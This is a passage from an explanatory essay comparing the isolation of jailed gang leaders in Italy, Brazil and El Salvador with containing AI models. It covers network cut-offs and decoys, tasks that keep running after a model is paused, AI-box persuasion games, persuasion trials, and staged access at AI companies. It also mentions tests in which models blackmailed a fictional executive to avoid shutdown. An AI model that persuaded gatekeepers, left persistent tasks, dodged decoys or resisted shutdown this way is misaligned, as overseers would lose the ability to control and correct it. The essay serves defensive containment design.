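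The operator has better tools than a prison. Cutting a computer off from the network works like jamming a phone, but without the risk of blocking a neighbour's 911 call. If the system needs some connections, the operator can block everything except a short list, as managed access does, and record whatever else the system tries to reach. That record should come from equipment the system cannot alter. The operator can also pay a team to try to get a short message out without using the official channel, and time how long it takes.

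Leaving an unplanned route open to watch it, as the FBI did with White's phones, would be much riskier with an AI, because a single leak could be irreversible. It is safer to set up a decoy that looks like an open internet connection but leads nowhere, and that raises an alarm whenever the system tries to use it. A system that recognised the decoy would leave it alone, so the absence of an alarm would be only weak evidence of safety.

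## Isolating gang leaders in Italy, Brazil and El Salvador

Blocking an inmate's phone can stop him from giving new orders, but it doesn't cancel the ones he has already given, and his followers may attack prison staff in revenge. Italy, Brazil and El Salvador have all tried to isolate the leaders of large criminal organisations. Their experience helps to distinguish these effects, but only roughly, because the governments usually changed several other things at the same time.

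### Italy's hard prison regime

In May 1992 the Sicilian Mafia, Cosa Nostra, killed the judge Giovanni Falcone with a bomb under a motorway. The government responded with a decree that let the justice minister suspend ordinary prison rules for mafia inmates. It began using this power, contained in Article 41-bis of the prison law, in July, after another bomb killed Falcone's colleague Paolo Borsellino. Parliament made the power permanent in 2002 and tightened the restrictions in 2009.

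Italy's Article 41-bis is meant to cut a boss off from his clan. An inmate gets one hour-long visit from relatives a month, normally through a glass screen, and staff record it. If he has no visit, he may make a recorded ten-minute phone call. Staff read his letters, and he may mix with no more than three other inmates. The first order lasts four years, and the minister can renew it for two years at a time. As with SAMs in the United States, years without trouble don't guarantee release from the regime, because under the law the passage of time alone does not prove that an inmate has lost his ties to the clan.

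Italy applies these rules to far more people than the few dozen Americans under SAMs. Blitz Quotidiano reported that the number rose from 573 in May 2008 to 690 under the same justice minister. The 690 included 266 members of the Camorra, 244 of the Sicilian Mafia and 121 bosses of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. The total has since passed 750, according to L'Unione Sarda's *The government's plan for Article 41 bis is official*. If each prisoner had a one-hour visit every month, five full-time listeners could cover the roughly 750 hours of conversation.

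Messages have still got out. In 2008 police arrested the wife of Salvino Madonia, a Palermo boss, and accused her of carrying coded messages from him and his brothers, who were all under 41-bis. Giuseppe Graviano, who helped organise Cosa Nostra's bombings, fathered a son in the 1990s while under the regime, and later told a court that he had taken advantage of a lapse by the guards. If he could arrange that, he could presumably have passed on a message too.

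Monitoring has also had successes. In 2013 microphones in a Milan prison yard recorded Salvatore Riina, Cosa Nostra's former head, telling another inmate that the prosecutor Nino Di Matteo should die. The authorities increased Di Matteo's protection. They can use a recording like this to protect the target, but it can't show whether the inmate had already passed the same wish to someone by another route.

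### Did it weaken the mafia?

Cosa Nostra's leaders wanted to get rid of 41-bis. In 1993 the organisation set off bombs in Florence, Milan and Rome, killing ten people. A list of demands it allegedly sent to the state included abolishing the regime and reviewing the convictions from a mass trial of its members. That November the justice minister let more than 300 of the orders expire, and he later said he had hoped to prevent more massacres. The bombings look like retaliation that partly worked. They are weaker evidence that isolation had damaged the organisation, since the bosses may have hated the regime just because it was harsh.

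Better evidence comes from Palermo. The city's bosses used to make joint decisions in a commission, which seems to have stopped meeting after police arrested Riina in January 1993. He spent most of his remaining 24 years under 41-bis. Investigators said that several bosses met to revive the commission in May 2018, six months after he died, and police arrested dozens of people that December. If the investigators were right, Riina had remained head of the commission until his death, and nobody could replace him even though isolation kept him from running it.

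Mafia killings in Italy fell from around 700 in 1991 to a few dozen a year by the late 2010s. But the state had also arrested most of Cosa Nostra's leaders and offered shorter sentences to members who testified, and Riina's successor, Bernardo Provenzano, preferred to avoid public violence. The 'Ndrangheta grew richer over the same decades, although its bosses were also subject to 41-bis. Italy applied the regime to leading bosses across the country, so there is no similar group of clans whose leaders it did not isolate.

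The regime is hard on inmates, who spend most of the day alone in a cell, sometimes for decades. Testifying against their associates is a reliable way out, which critics regard as coercion. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights found that Italy had treated Provenzano inhumanly by renewing his order in 2016, when he was too ill to follow a conversation. The regime has also spread beyond the mafia. In 2022 the government applied it to Alfredo Cospito, an anarchist who had been publishing articles from prison, and he went on hunger strike for about six months. During the strike, anarchists burned an Italian diplomat's car in Athens.

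Italy's Constitutional Court has gradually loosened the rules. It removed a limit on meetings with lawyers in 2013 and a ban on cooking in 2018. In 2022 it ended the censorship of letters between inmates and their lawyers, ruling that the law could not presume lawyers to be accomplices. Cooking has little to do with passing orders, so lifting that ban probably did not weaken security. The ruling on letters reopened a privileged channel. Lynne Stewart's case shows that a lawyer can abuse such a channel, but most lawyers would not.

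A 2025 ruling requires that inmates under the regime get at least four hours outdoors a day. According to L'Unione Sarda, this is hard to provide in prisons that also hold ordinary inmates, and the government plans to move everyone under the regime from 12 prisons to seven that would hold no one else. Three would be in Sardinia, where a regional official objected that the inmates' families would move to the island and bring crime with them.

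### São Paulo, May 2006

The Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC, First Command of the Capital) began in a São Paulo prison in 1993, a year after military police killed 111 inmates at the city's Carandiru prison. By 2018 the gang had about 29,000 members and controlled more than 135 prisons in São Paulo state, according to *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (Lessing and Denyer Willis, 2019).

In May 2006 the state of São Paulo moved 765 inmates, many of them important PCC members, to a maximum-security prison in Presidente Venceslau, 600 kilometres from the state capital. According to Pimentel's *São Paulo under attack (II)* (2006), the gang began attacking police on 12 May while inmates rioted across the state. Attackers also burned buses and targeted banks, and much of the city of São Paulo shut down. Adorno and Salla, in *Organized criminality in prisons and the attacks of the PCC*, count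 rebellions in 73 prisons and describe a network that relied on mobile phones, clandestine telephone exchanges and human messengers.

Coroners recorded 439 gunshot deaths in the state between 12 and 20 May, far more than in the weeks before or after. The gang did not cause all of them. A five-year study by Harvard Law School's human rights clinic and the Brazilian group Justiça Global counted 43 dead state officials and found signs that 122 of the killings were executions by police, mostly in reprisal.

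Although the attacks followed the transfer, moving the leaders probably affected when the violence started and how far it spread more than whether it happened. According to IPS, the authorities apparently knew of a coordinated prison uprising planned for that Sunday and moved the leaders to try to prevent it. The Harvard study found that police had been extorting money from PCC leaders for at least a year, partly by kidnapping their relatives, and that the attacks were largely a response to this.

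On 14 May the PCC's leader, Marco Willians Herbas Camacho, known as Marcola, was in another maximum-security prison, Presidente Bernardes. According to court testimony obtained by Hisayasu (2015) from a police official who attended a meeting there that day, the state had flown in a lawyer representing the gang and let her bring mobile phones into the prison. She had proposed that the attacks would stop if the people directing them heard that Marcola was unharmed and that police would not beat the rioting inmates. Marcola wouldn't use a phone himself, but he allowed a trusted inmate to pass on the message. The call took several attempts, and the official supposed that someone had switched off the prison's phone blocker. The official said the attacks stopped that day and the next.

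The state government has always denied making a deal, and the violence might have been fading anyway. But if the testimony is accurate, Marcola was isolated enough to need officials' help to make a call, and the attacks continued without him. His isolation had also cut off the person best placed to end them.

The campaign later resumed. A US diplomatic cable from June, published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, describes a plot against prison staff near the city while the top leaders were under constant guard in Presidente Venceslau. Adorno and Salla recount that in August kidnappers seized a television reporter and freed him after his network broadcast a three-minute PCC message. Prison rules could not have prevented that broadcast.

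### Rules that replace orders

The gang's own files help explain why it could function with little direction. In 2012 police arrested two PCC members, a bookkeeper and a disciplinarian, whose files covered most of São Paulo state outside the capital. Lessing and Denyer Willis analysed hundreds of the documents, dating from 2011 and 2012, after a state official gave copies to one of them.

In the five months covered by the financial records, the gang supplied 550 kilograms of crack and 90 of powder cocaine to about 500 dealers in 89 municipalities. It supplied the drugs on credit, and the surviving paperwork lists 1,134 such deliveries. Leaders in prison could hardly have approved each one, and the system did not require them to. Members rotated through the standard posts of regional manager, bookkeeper, messenger and disciplinarian, so the work could continue after an arrest.

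Debt is where such a business would seem to need a boss, because a dealer who has sold the drugs may be tempted to keep the money. The PCC handled this with a fixed scale of punishments:

| Who owes money | What happens |
|---|---|
| A member, first time | A 15-day suspension, then expulsion if he still hasn't paid |
| A member, second time | A 90-day suspension and 15 more days to pay, then expulsion |
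| A member, third time | Automatic expulsion |
| An affiliate who has not joined | An immediate 20-day suspension |

In January 2012 the gang's central managers, most of whom were in a single prison, announced that suspensions for overdue debts would become automatic the following month. The local disciplinarian would no longer have to tell each debtor in person. One message replaced a long series of decisions. Once members know a rule, they can follow it without receiving any further message, whereas a coded order to attack requires sending at least one bit.

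The punishments were surprisingly mild, and only one of 203 involved violence (an execution). But even a short suspension could damage a dealer's reputation across the organisation without a leader having to threaten anyone, because the gang kept detailed records of each member's past offences that other members could consult.

The gang's leaders kept some decisions for themselves. They authorised expulsions, cancelled debts that nobody could collect, and approved a plan to lend guns and money to members leaving prison. Strict isolation might therefore have slowed the gang's response to new problems, even if it didn't affect daily sales. For instance, bad debts would have stayed in the gang's accounts, and regional managers might have started making up their own rules.

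Marcola testified that he had replaced the founders' "pyramid" in 2002 and that his own leadership ended with it. He had an obvious reason to say so, since he was accused of running the gang, but the files support part of his account. However, they cover less than a year and leave out the capital, the PCC's main drug market, and the leaders could still send messages during that period. The files therefore show how little the leaders needed to say, but not how long the organisation would have lasted if they had said nothing.

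### The transfers of 2019

In February 2019 Brazil moved Marcola and 21 other PCC members to federal prisons. Prosecutors and judges had received threats when rumours of the move began in 2018, and the authorities had foiled a plan to break the leaders out, according to The Brazilian Report (2019).

Brazil's federal prisons keep each inmate alone in a cell for all but two hours a day and allow him no television or radio. Relatives and lawyers usually speak to him through a partition (Duarte, *Uma questão de força?*, 2022). The first of these prisons opened in 2006, and there are now five. The one in Brasília held 76 inmates in November 2025, according to Correio Braziliense's *Chefes do crime isolados na capital* (2025).

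No wave of attacks like that of 2006 followed. A few weeks later, Sergio Moro, the justice minister, called the operation effective and free of incidents, Rápido no Ar reported, though he was judging his own work. This time officials had planned the operation secretly for a month and a half, and they moved 22 people instead of 765. Either difference could explain the calm, and so could a decision by the gang that open war would hurt its business.

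Retaliation can also come later. In March 2023 police arrested people they accused of planning to kidnap or kill Moro, by then a senator. Investigators also broke up two PCC plans to attack officials and bomb public buildings, according to a separate Rápido no Ar report. The apparent motive was anger at federal prisons' rules, including the ban on intimate visits and the recording of conversations with lawyers. In the federal prison at Porto Velho, officers seized notes about using violence to make the authorities reconsider.

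Those notes also show that isolation in federal prisons is incomplete. In June 2026 a Supreme Court justice cited an exchange of notes between leaders of another gang, the Comando Vermelho, inside a federal prison (Cappelli and Gayoso, 2026). Isolation is incomplete in state prisons too. In 2019 officers searching a sewage box below gang leaders' cells at Presidente Venceslau found notes about planned attacks on officials (Mac Cord, 2026). The notes mentioned a woman who collected officials' addresses, which led investigators to a transport company 300 metres from the prison.

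Prosecutors say that Marcola and his brother still influence the PCC through relatives, lawyers and clandestine networks, Itabira Online reports. The brothers' lawyers point out that both men have been in maximum-security federal prisons since 2019. The two claims don't directly address each other, because a gang can go on making money for its leader without hearing from him. In August 2025 investigators linked the PCC to a fuel business whose roughly 1,000 petrol stations had handled 52 billion reais in about four years. If they were right, the gang's finances did well after the brothers were moved to federal prison.

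The gang's leadership may have fared worse. In a recorded conversation that prosecutors later used in court, Marcola called another leader, Roberto Soriano, a psychopath. A jury convicted Soriano in 2023 of ordering the murder of Melissa de Almeida Araújo, a psychologist at a federal prison. Some leaders sided with Marcola and others turned against him. The split grew after they entered the federal system, according to A Gazeta do Amapá. Isolation may have made the quarrel harder to settle, but the recording would have caused trouble in any prison.

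Brazil's violent deaths fell by almost a fifth in 2019. They had already started falling in 2018, and a truce between gangs in some states may have contributed, so the transfer of 22 men can't confidently be credited with much of the fall. *Does a Federal Penitentiary impact crime?* (Mosca, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the most careful study available, compared homicides around the federal prison at Catanduvas with a weighted average of similar places without one. It found only a temporary local increase, but it didn't measure whether the prison weakened the gangs whose leaders it held.

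Moving leaders can help a gang. São Paulo sent PCC leaders to other states in 1997 and 1998, and a congressional inquiry later called this a serious mistake that had spread the organisation's ideas. Some researchers think federal prisons repeated the mistake by bringing leaders from different states together. Duarte found conflicting views on this among the officials and documents she studied, and her data end in 2018.

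The regime also harms inmates. Marcola's relatives petitioned a judge after finding him disoriented and confused on visits, according to another report in A Gazeta do Amapá. They said he had had no contact with other inmates since March of that year. Families have an interest in better conditions, but such long isolation could plausibly cause confusion.

### The truce in El Salvador

El Salvador provides the clearest evidence that jailed leaders could control violence outside. In March 2012 the government moved about 30 leaders of two rival gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, from the maximum-security prison at Zacatecoluca to ordinary prisons, where they could see their families and talk to gang members more easily. In return, the leaders told their gangs to stop killing one another. A former guerrilla and a Catholic bishop mediated the deal. Within weeks, homicides fell from about 14 a day to fewer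 than six.

| Year | Official homicides, approximate | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 4,370 | Leading gang members were in maximum security |
| 2012 | 2,590 | Truce and transfers from March |
| 2013 | 2,510 | The government began to withdraw its support |
| 2014 | 3,920 | The truce collapsed |
| 2015 | 6,660 | Leaders went back to maximum security |
| 2016 | 5,280 | New communication restrictions from April |
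| 2018 | 3,350 | The restrictions became permanent |
| 2021 | 1,150 | Alleged secret talks with the gangs |
| 2022 | 500 | Mass detention from March |
| 2024 | 110 | Mass detention continued |

The only comparison is with the months before the truce, but violence fell so suddenly that slower changes in the economy or policing can't easily explain it. It also fell when the leaders gained more freedom to communicate, which is the opposite of what a simple theory of isolation would predict. The leaders were using their influence to restrain violence, with the government's help.

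The official figures may overstate the fall in murders. Reports of disappearances increased, and gangs may have hidden some bodies to keep the count down. Extortion continued, so people in gang areas were less likely to be killed but not much freer. Gang leaders also learned from the truce that they could win better conditions by reducing murders, which gave them a reason to keep the ability to increase the killing again.

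The return to maximum security in 2015 coincided with the worst year in the table. Isolation doesn't explain the whole increase, because killings had already risen as the truce collapsed and the police were fighting the gangs more aggressively. The figures fit retaliation, a breakdown of central control and an ordinary gang war about equally well.

### From sealed cells to mass detention

In April 2016 El Salvador imposed what it called extraordinary measures in seven prisons. Staff kept gang members locked in their cells and stopped family visits, and the government made telephone companies block signals around the prisons. Homicides fell by about 40 percent between March and April.

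Nobody can say how much of the fall in killings came from cutting off inmates' communication. The gangs had announced in late March that they would stop killing, hoping to persuade the government not to impose the measures, and in April the government also sent new police and army units against them. The lower numbers lasted, which slightly favours the government's account. The measures seriously harmed inmates. Tuberculosis spread in the crowded cells, and in 2018 a United Nations expert on unlawful killings called the conditions inhuman.

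El Salvador's gangs could still kill on a large scale despite the measures. More than 70 people were killed in a few days in April 2020. President Nayib Bukele's government responded by putting members of rival gangs in the same cells and covering the cell fronts with metal sheets to stop inmates exchanging hand signals. In 2021 the US Treasury accused two of his officials of secretly negotiating a deal in which jailed leaders would keep homicides down in return for money and privileges. Bukele denied it. If the accusation is true, the low homicide figures before 2022 aren't evidence that isolation worked, because the government was paying the leaders to send orders to their gangs.

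In late March 2022, gangs in El Salvador killed 87 people in three days. The news site El Faro later published recordings in which one of the accused officials attributed the killings to a broken agreement with MS-13. Congress declared a state of exception that suspended several constitutional rights, and has renewed it ever since. By the end of 2025, police had arrested more than 90,000 of the country's roughly six million people.

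El Salvador's official homicide count fell to around 110 in 2024 and fell again in 2025. The government leaves out some deaths, including people killed by the security forces and some bodies found in hidden graves. But even if the true figure for 2024 were twice as high, it would still be about 80 percent below the 2021 figure.

El Salvador is poor evidence about isolating leaders, because the government also locked up most of the people who would have carried out their orders. Even a leader with a phone would have had trouble finding an armed follower on the street. The arrests probably had much more effect than the prison restrictions, though there were arrests in every region, so none can serve as a comparison.

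El Salvador's crackdown has done great harm. The authorities can hold people for 15 days before bringing them to court, up from three, and courts can try hundreds of defendants at once. Rights groups have counted more than 400 deaths in custody. The government has released about 8,000 people, so it had detained thousands whom it could not show to be gang members. Many other detainees have had no contact with their families since their arrest.

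### Tasks that outlive the pause

Stopping a gang leader from giving new orders has the most direct counterpart in AI, because an operator can pause a model completely. A paused model produces no text, whereas even Italy's strictest prisons could not reliably stop a boss from sending messages, since he might bribe a guard to pass one on.

The harder problem is work the model has already started. It might have written a program that runs every night, or given tasks to other AI systems that don't need to consult it again. It could also have left notes that a later copy of the model will read. None of this has to be malicious, and most of it will be what a customer wanted. But if one of these tasks is harmful, pausing the model won't stop it, just as isolating a PCC leader didn't stop an automatic suspension.

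An operator can limit this by giving every delegated task an expiry date. Suppose a system starts 200 tasks a day and each can run for a week. When the operator pauses the system, up to 1,400 could still be running. If each task expires after a day unless a person renews it, there will be at most 200. But some useful tasks, such as backups, will stop because somebody forgot to renew them. Finished programs are harder to deal with, because a customer may have copied them somewhere the operator can't reach.

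The operator also needs a way to cancel tasks without the model's help. In São Paulo, officials had to carry a phone to Marcola because they had no way of their own to reach the people directing the attacks. An operator would be in much the same position if it had to restart a suspect model to find out which tasks the model had started. It would do better to keep its own record, outside the model's control, of each task, where it runs and how to stop it. If that record is incomplete, the remaining option, similar to El Salvador's, is to shut down every system the model might have instructed, even though most of them were doing nothing wrong.

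The comparison with gangs is looser for retaliation. A gang has members outside who are angry about their leader's treatment. A model usually has no such supporters, although some users defended GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced it. To retaliate, the model would have to act before the restrictions took effect or leave something behind that acted afterwards. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to shut them down. The situation was artificial and left the models few other ways to reach their goals, so the tests show that such behaviour is possible but not that it is likely.

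An operator could be reluctant to restrict a model even if the model never threatens anyone. If hospitals or banks depend on the model, pausing it will hurt them, and the operator may delay to avoid that harm, much as São Paulo's government agreed to a meeting in a prison to avoid further harm. Operators can reduce that pressure by keeping a simpler replacement ready and practising the switch to it before anything goes wrong.

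## Persuading a gatekeeper through text

An operator can confine or pause a model, but people still decide when to widen its access, and the model may be able to talk to those people. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, tested whether talk alone could get an AI released. In a private chat channel, he played a confined AI and another person played its gatekeeper. The gatekeeper let him out, and a second gatekeeper did the same a few months later. The first would have received $10 for keeping him in, and the second $20.

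### The rules of the game

The first two games had almost no rules except secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky then published fuller rules. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time but may resist in any way, including by using bad logic or simply refusing. The AI player can promise anything within the story, such as a cure for cancer, but can't offer real money or make real threats. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses to release the AI, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count.

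The rules also remove protections that a real gatekeeper could have. One person has sole power to release the AI and may not consult friends. If he wants to test the cure, the AI player decides what the test finds. If he asks for a week to think, the players pretend the week has passed.

In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky described three more games, which he played after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked how he behaved when losing.

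Other people have had mixed results. Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games with no time limit and, according to LessWrong, won many of them but not all. A LessWrong user called Tuxedage lost a game in January 2013. That September he won one game as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, which he reported in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. He lost two more before the month ended. He thought gatekeepers should win by default. *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*, from 2022, describes a gatekeeper's win, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper's loss in a game between two people who lived together.

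### Why the games give no rate

The games show that someone who has firmly decided to keep an AI confined can be talked out of it. Yudkowsky's first two opponents had believed that they couldn't be. He argued that failing to think of an argument that would persuade you is weak evidence that none exists.

The AI-box games can't show how often a gatekeeper would give in. Yudkowsky won three games out of five. Even if his opponents had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15 to 95 percent. But his opponents had sought him out, and most belonged to a small community that took stories about superintelligence seriously. Corwin approached his own opponents, which may have produced a different bias. Games that ended in an unremarkable refusal may also have gone unreported.

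Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret so that readers couldn't dismiss his argument by saying it would not have worked on them. That is a fair concern, but the secrecy also stops anyone from checking whether a gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would apply only to a game. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The games may understate or overstate how easily a real AI could persuade a gatekeeper to release it. A person played the AI, and a very capable system might argue better. But the gatekeeper was releasing a fictional AI and had at most some money to lose. Yudkowsky did worse when more money was at stake, though the later opponents also seemed more curious than convinced that no AI could persuade them, so money may not explain the difference.

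SoundLogic, a gatekeeper who lost by releasing Tuxedage, apparently wrote afterwards that he no longer stood by the decision, though he didn't consider it a momentary lapse. A real gatekeeper who changed his mind a day later might be too late to reverse the release.

### Trials with thousands of people

Controlled trials avoid many of these problems. Researchers randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation with a real model or to some alternative, compare the results, and publish their methods. However, they usually measure opinion.

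Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale. About 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Models persuaded best when instructed to supply facts and evidence, but this instruction made some of them less accurate. The share of accurate claims by one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent. Falsehoods didn't seem to be why the instruction worked, because telling another model to fabricate information made it no more persuasive.

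Chatbots shifted voters' views of election candidates less. David Rand and colleagues tested chatbots before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Their US study had 2,306 participants, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the AI moved support by nearly four points out of 100, and about a third of the shift remained weeks later. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the political right.

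Neither trial included skilled human persuaders. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi, Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people were paid to steer others towards particular answers in a quiz. The 1,242 participants included both persuaders and quiz takers, and the quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Those who worked alone got 70 percent right. Accuracy fell to 62 percent when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55 percent when the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not clearly more persuasive than the humans overall.

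Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point per question over the ten questions. People who remained confident in the right answer after Claude had argued for the wrong one were less likely to follow Claude later. They didn't become more suspicious of human persuaders in the same way.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test of AI persuasion so far. It compared models with several groups of human persuaders, who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. One group was made up of debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved people on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat.

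| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | 13.9 |

No individual human persuader reliably beat the AI. But the unrestricted AI sent messages averaging 294 words almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI similarly, it only tied with the coached debaters.

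Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People were also poor at spotting false claims, and their sense that the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

### From an opinion to a broken rule

A gatekeeper could become 14 points more sympathetic to releasing an AI and still refuse. An average shift can mean that everyone moved a little but nobody did anything they had been determined not to do. In the debater trial, however, 48 percent of those who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

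*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with nearly 15,000 British adults, in which models asked people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If gatekeepers are similar, the most worrying one is someone who already half believes that the AI deserves more freedom, as the Google engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe about LaMDA.

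Signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus are small acts that break no rule. People in the debater trial gave away more of the bonus after talking to an AI than after talking to a professional fundraiser. No published trial seems to have measured whether an AI could persuade a trained employee to knowingly break a security rule, so the evidence has to come from related cases.

The closest parallel to persuading a gatekeeper through text is probably a hospital experiment. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger posing as a doctor telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules forbade taking such an order by telephone, yet 21 of the nurses set out to give the drug before an observer stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with a drug that nurses knew and let them consult colleagues.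 Only two of 18 prepared the dose. The second study changed several things at once, so it can't show how much consulting colleagues helped, but the two experiments suggest that compliance depends heavily on the situation.

The nurses thought they were obeying a doctor, whereas a gatekeeper knows that he is talking to an AI. Security breaches often depend on the kind of deception that fooled the nurses. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites a Verizon report that attributed 17 percent of data breaches to social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access. This figure isn't limited to AI and doesn't show how many attempts fail. In a 2024 experiment with 101 volunteers, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that 54 percent clicked a link in phishing emails that an AI system had produced on its own. Emails by human experts did equally well, while 12 percent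 clicked a link in generic phishing emails. But clicking a link is a careless mistake, and most people who make it don't know they are helping an attacker.

An AI could plausibly get some employees to make a mistake, but it is less certain that it could persuade one to release it deliberately. An operator should guard against both, because a gatekeeper who approves a harmless-looking connection may widen the AI's access without deciding to let it out.

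### Is there a ceiling?

Yudkowsky thinks a mind much more capable than a person's could take over that person's mind through text. Several findings support a weaker version of this claim. Models have already outperformed some of the best human debaters with little more than written instructions and a median of 14 minutes per conversation. A contained system might talk to the same gatekeeper for months. Special training can also make models more persuasive. In the 2025 trial of political issues, a small open model moved people about nine points instead of six when a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies each time.

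The average persuasiveness of today's models also doesn't set a limit on later ones. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined earlier studies and found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. Within a year, newer models had clearly beaten experts in long, fact-heavy conversations. The two results are compatible because the meta-analysis also found that success depended on the model and the kind of conversation.

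There are also good reasons to expect a limit to how persuasive an AI can be. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much 3.2 points. Telling a model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues likewise found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. And if the AI's advantage over debaters comes mostly from the amount it writes, that advantage can't grow indefinitely, because people can read only so fast.

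These findings make a slow rise in average persuasiveness more likely than a sudden jump, at least for political opinions. But nobody has tested a system far more capable than any person, and extrapolating from existing models can't rule out that such a system would have an ability they all lack.

A limit on how far arguments can move people on average would also be less reassuring than it sounds, because one unusual person could release the AI. Suppose people's willingness to release an AI follows a bell curve, and only those more than three standard deviations above the mean, about one in 740, would do it. If better arguments moved everyone up by half a standard deviation, the share would rise to about one in 160, making a release more than four times as likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows where the real threshold lies.

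### Protecting the gatekeeper

Warning gatekeepers is the easiest defence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a trial published in 2026, ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. But the American voters knew that a chatbot would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views. Deciding beforehand not to give in can also fail. Yudkowsky's first opponents were free to do that before the game began, and they still let him out.

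Adding gatekeepers helps only if more than one must agree. Suppose ten employees can each widen an AI's access, and each has a 1 percent chance of being talked into it in a given year. The chance that at least one gives in is nearly 10 percent, so giving more employees this power weakens containment. If two of them must approve, the chance falls to about 0.4 percent.

That calculation assumes that the employees' decisions are independent. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the AI finds an argument that would convince almost all of them, the total risk will be at least 1 percent no matter how many must approve. Yudkowsky suggested versions of his game with a committee of gatekeepers, but left it to others to play them. A trial with such a committee could measure how often people who read the same text make the same mistake.

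The approvals will be more independent if the approvers don't talk to the AI. An approver could see a colleague's written request and the results of outside tests, but never the AI's own words. The AI might still influence the approver through that colleague, much as an inmate can send a message through an honest lawyer. But it would have to persuade the colleague to make a case that withstands the approver's questions, and it couldn't answer those questions itself.

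Restricting an AI to short, slow messages may also help. The debater trial suggests that this would remove some of the AI's advantage but leave it as persuasive as a well-prepared expert. The operator could restrict only conversations with people who have some say over access, so other users would still get full answers. It could also check factual claims before these gatekeepers read them, since readers are bad at noticing false ones. If the checker marks each error, gatekeepers may learn to distrust the system, as the quiz takers did with Claude.

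A waiting period gives persuasion time to wear off and might have changed SoundLogic's decision. But it has to be long, because more than a third of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. The AI must also have no contact with the approvers while they wait, or it can persuade them again.

The operator can go further and fix the decision before anyone talks to the system. Staff could write down which tests it must pass to get a particular kind of access, and who will run them. A gatekeeper would then only have to check whether it had passed. This works better than a private resolution because colleagues can see when someone departs from it. Software can also block access until the required results are on file, whereas nothing stopped Hofling's nurses from taking the drug out of the cabinet, despite a rule against telephone orders.

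Written criteria can be wrong, however, and a real emergency might require access they don't allow. An AI that wanted to escape would have reason to describe its situation as an emergency. The operator could allow exceptions that expire within hours and require approval from someone who has had no contact with the system. Permanent changes to the criteria should take longer than ordinary approvals. Otherwise the AI could try to persuade the people who write the criteria instead of the gatekeeper.

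## How AI companies contain their models, and how a model differs from an inmate

The gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game decides whether a system that can only write should be able to do more. AI companies have mostly made that decision already by letting their models run programs, edit files, search the web and fill in forms, often without a person approving each step.

### How writing turns into acting

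A language model still produces only text when it uses a tool. It writes a short instruction, such as a request to open a web page, in an agreed format. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then writes its next instruction, and a long task can involve thousands of these steps. In a boxed system a person would read each instruction first, but here the software acts on it at once.

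How much a model can access depends on who is using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's lifecycle into three stages. The table draws on a Japanese summary of it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
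| Use by employees | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | The model's own training, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever its users connect it to | The model's own training, filters and later investigation |

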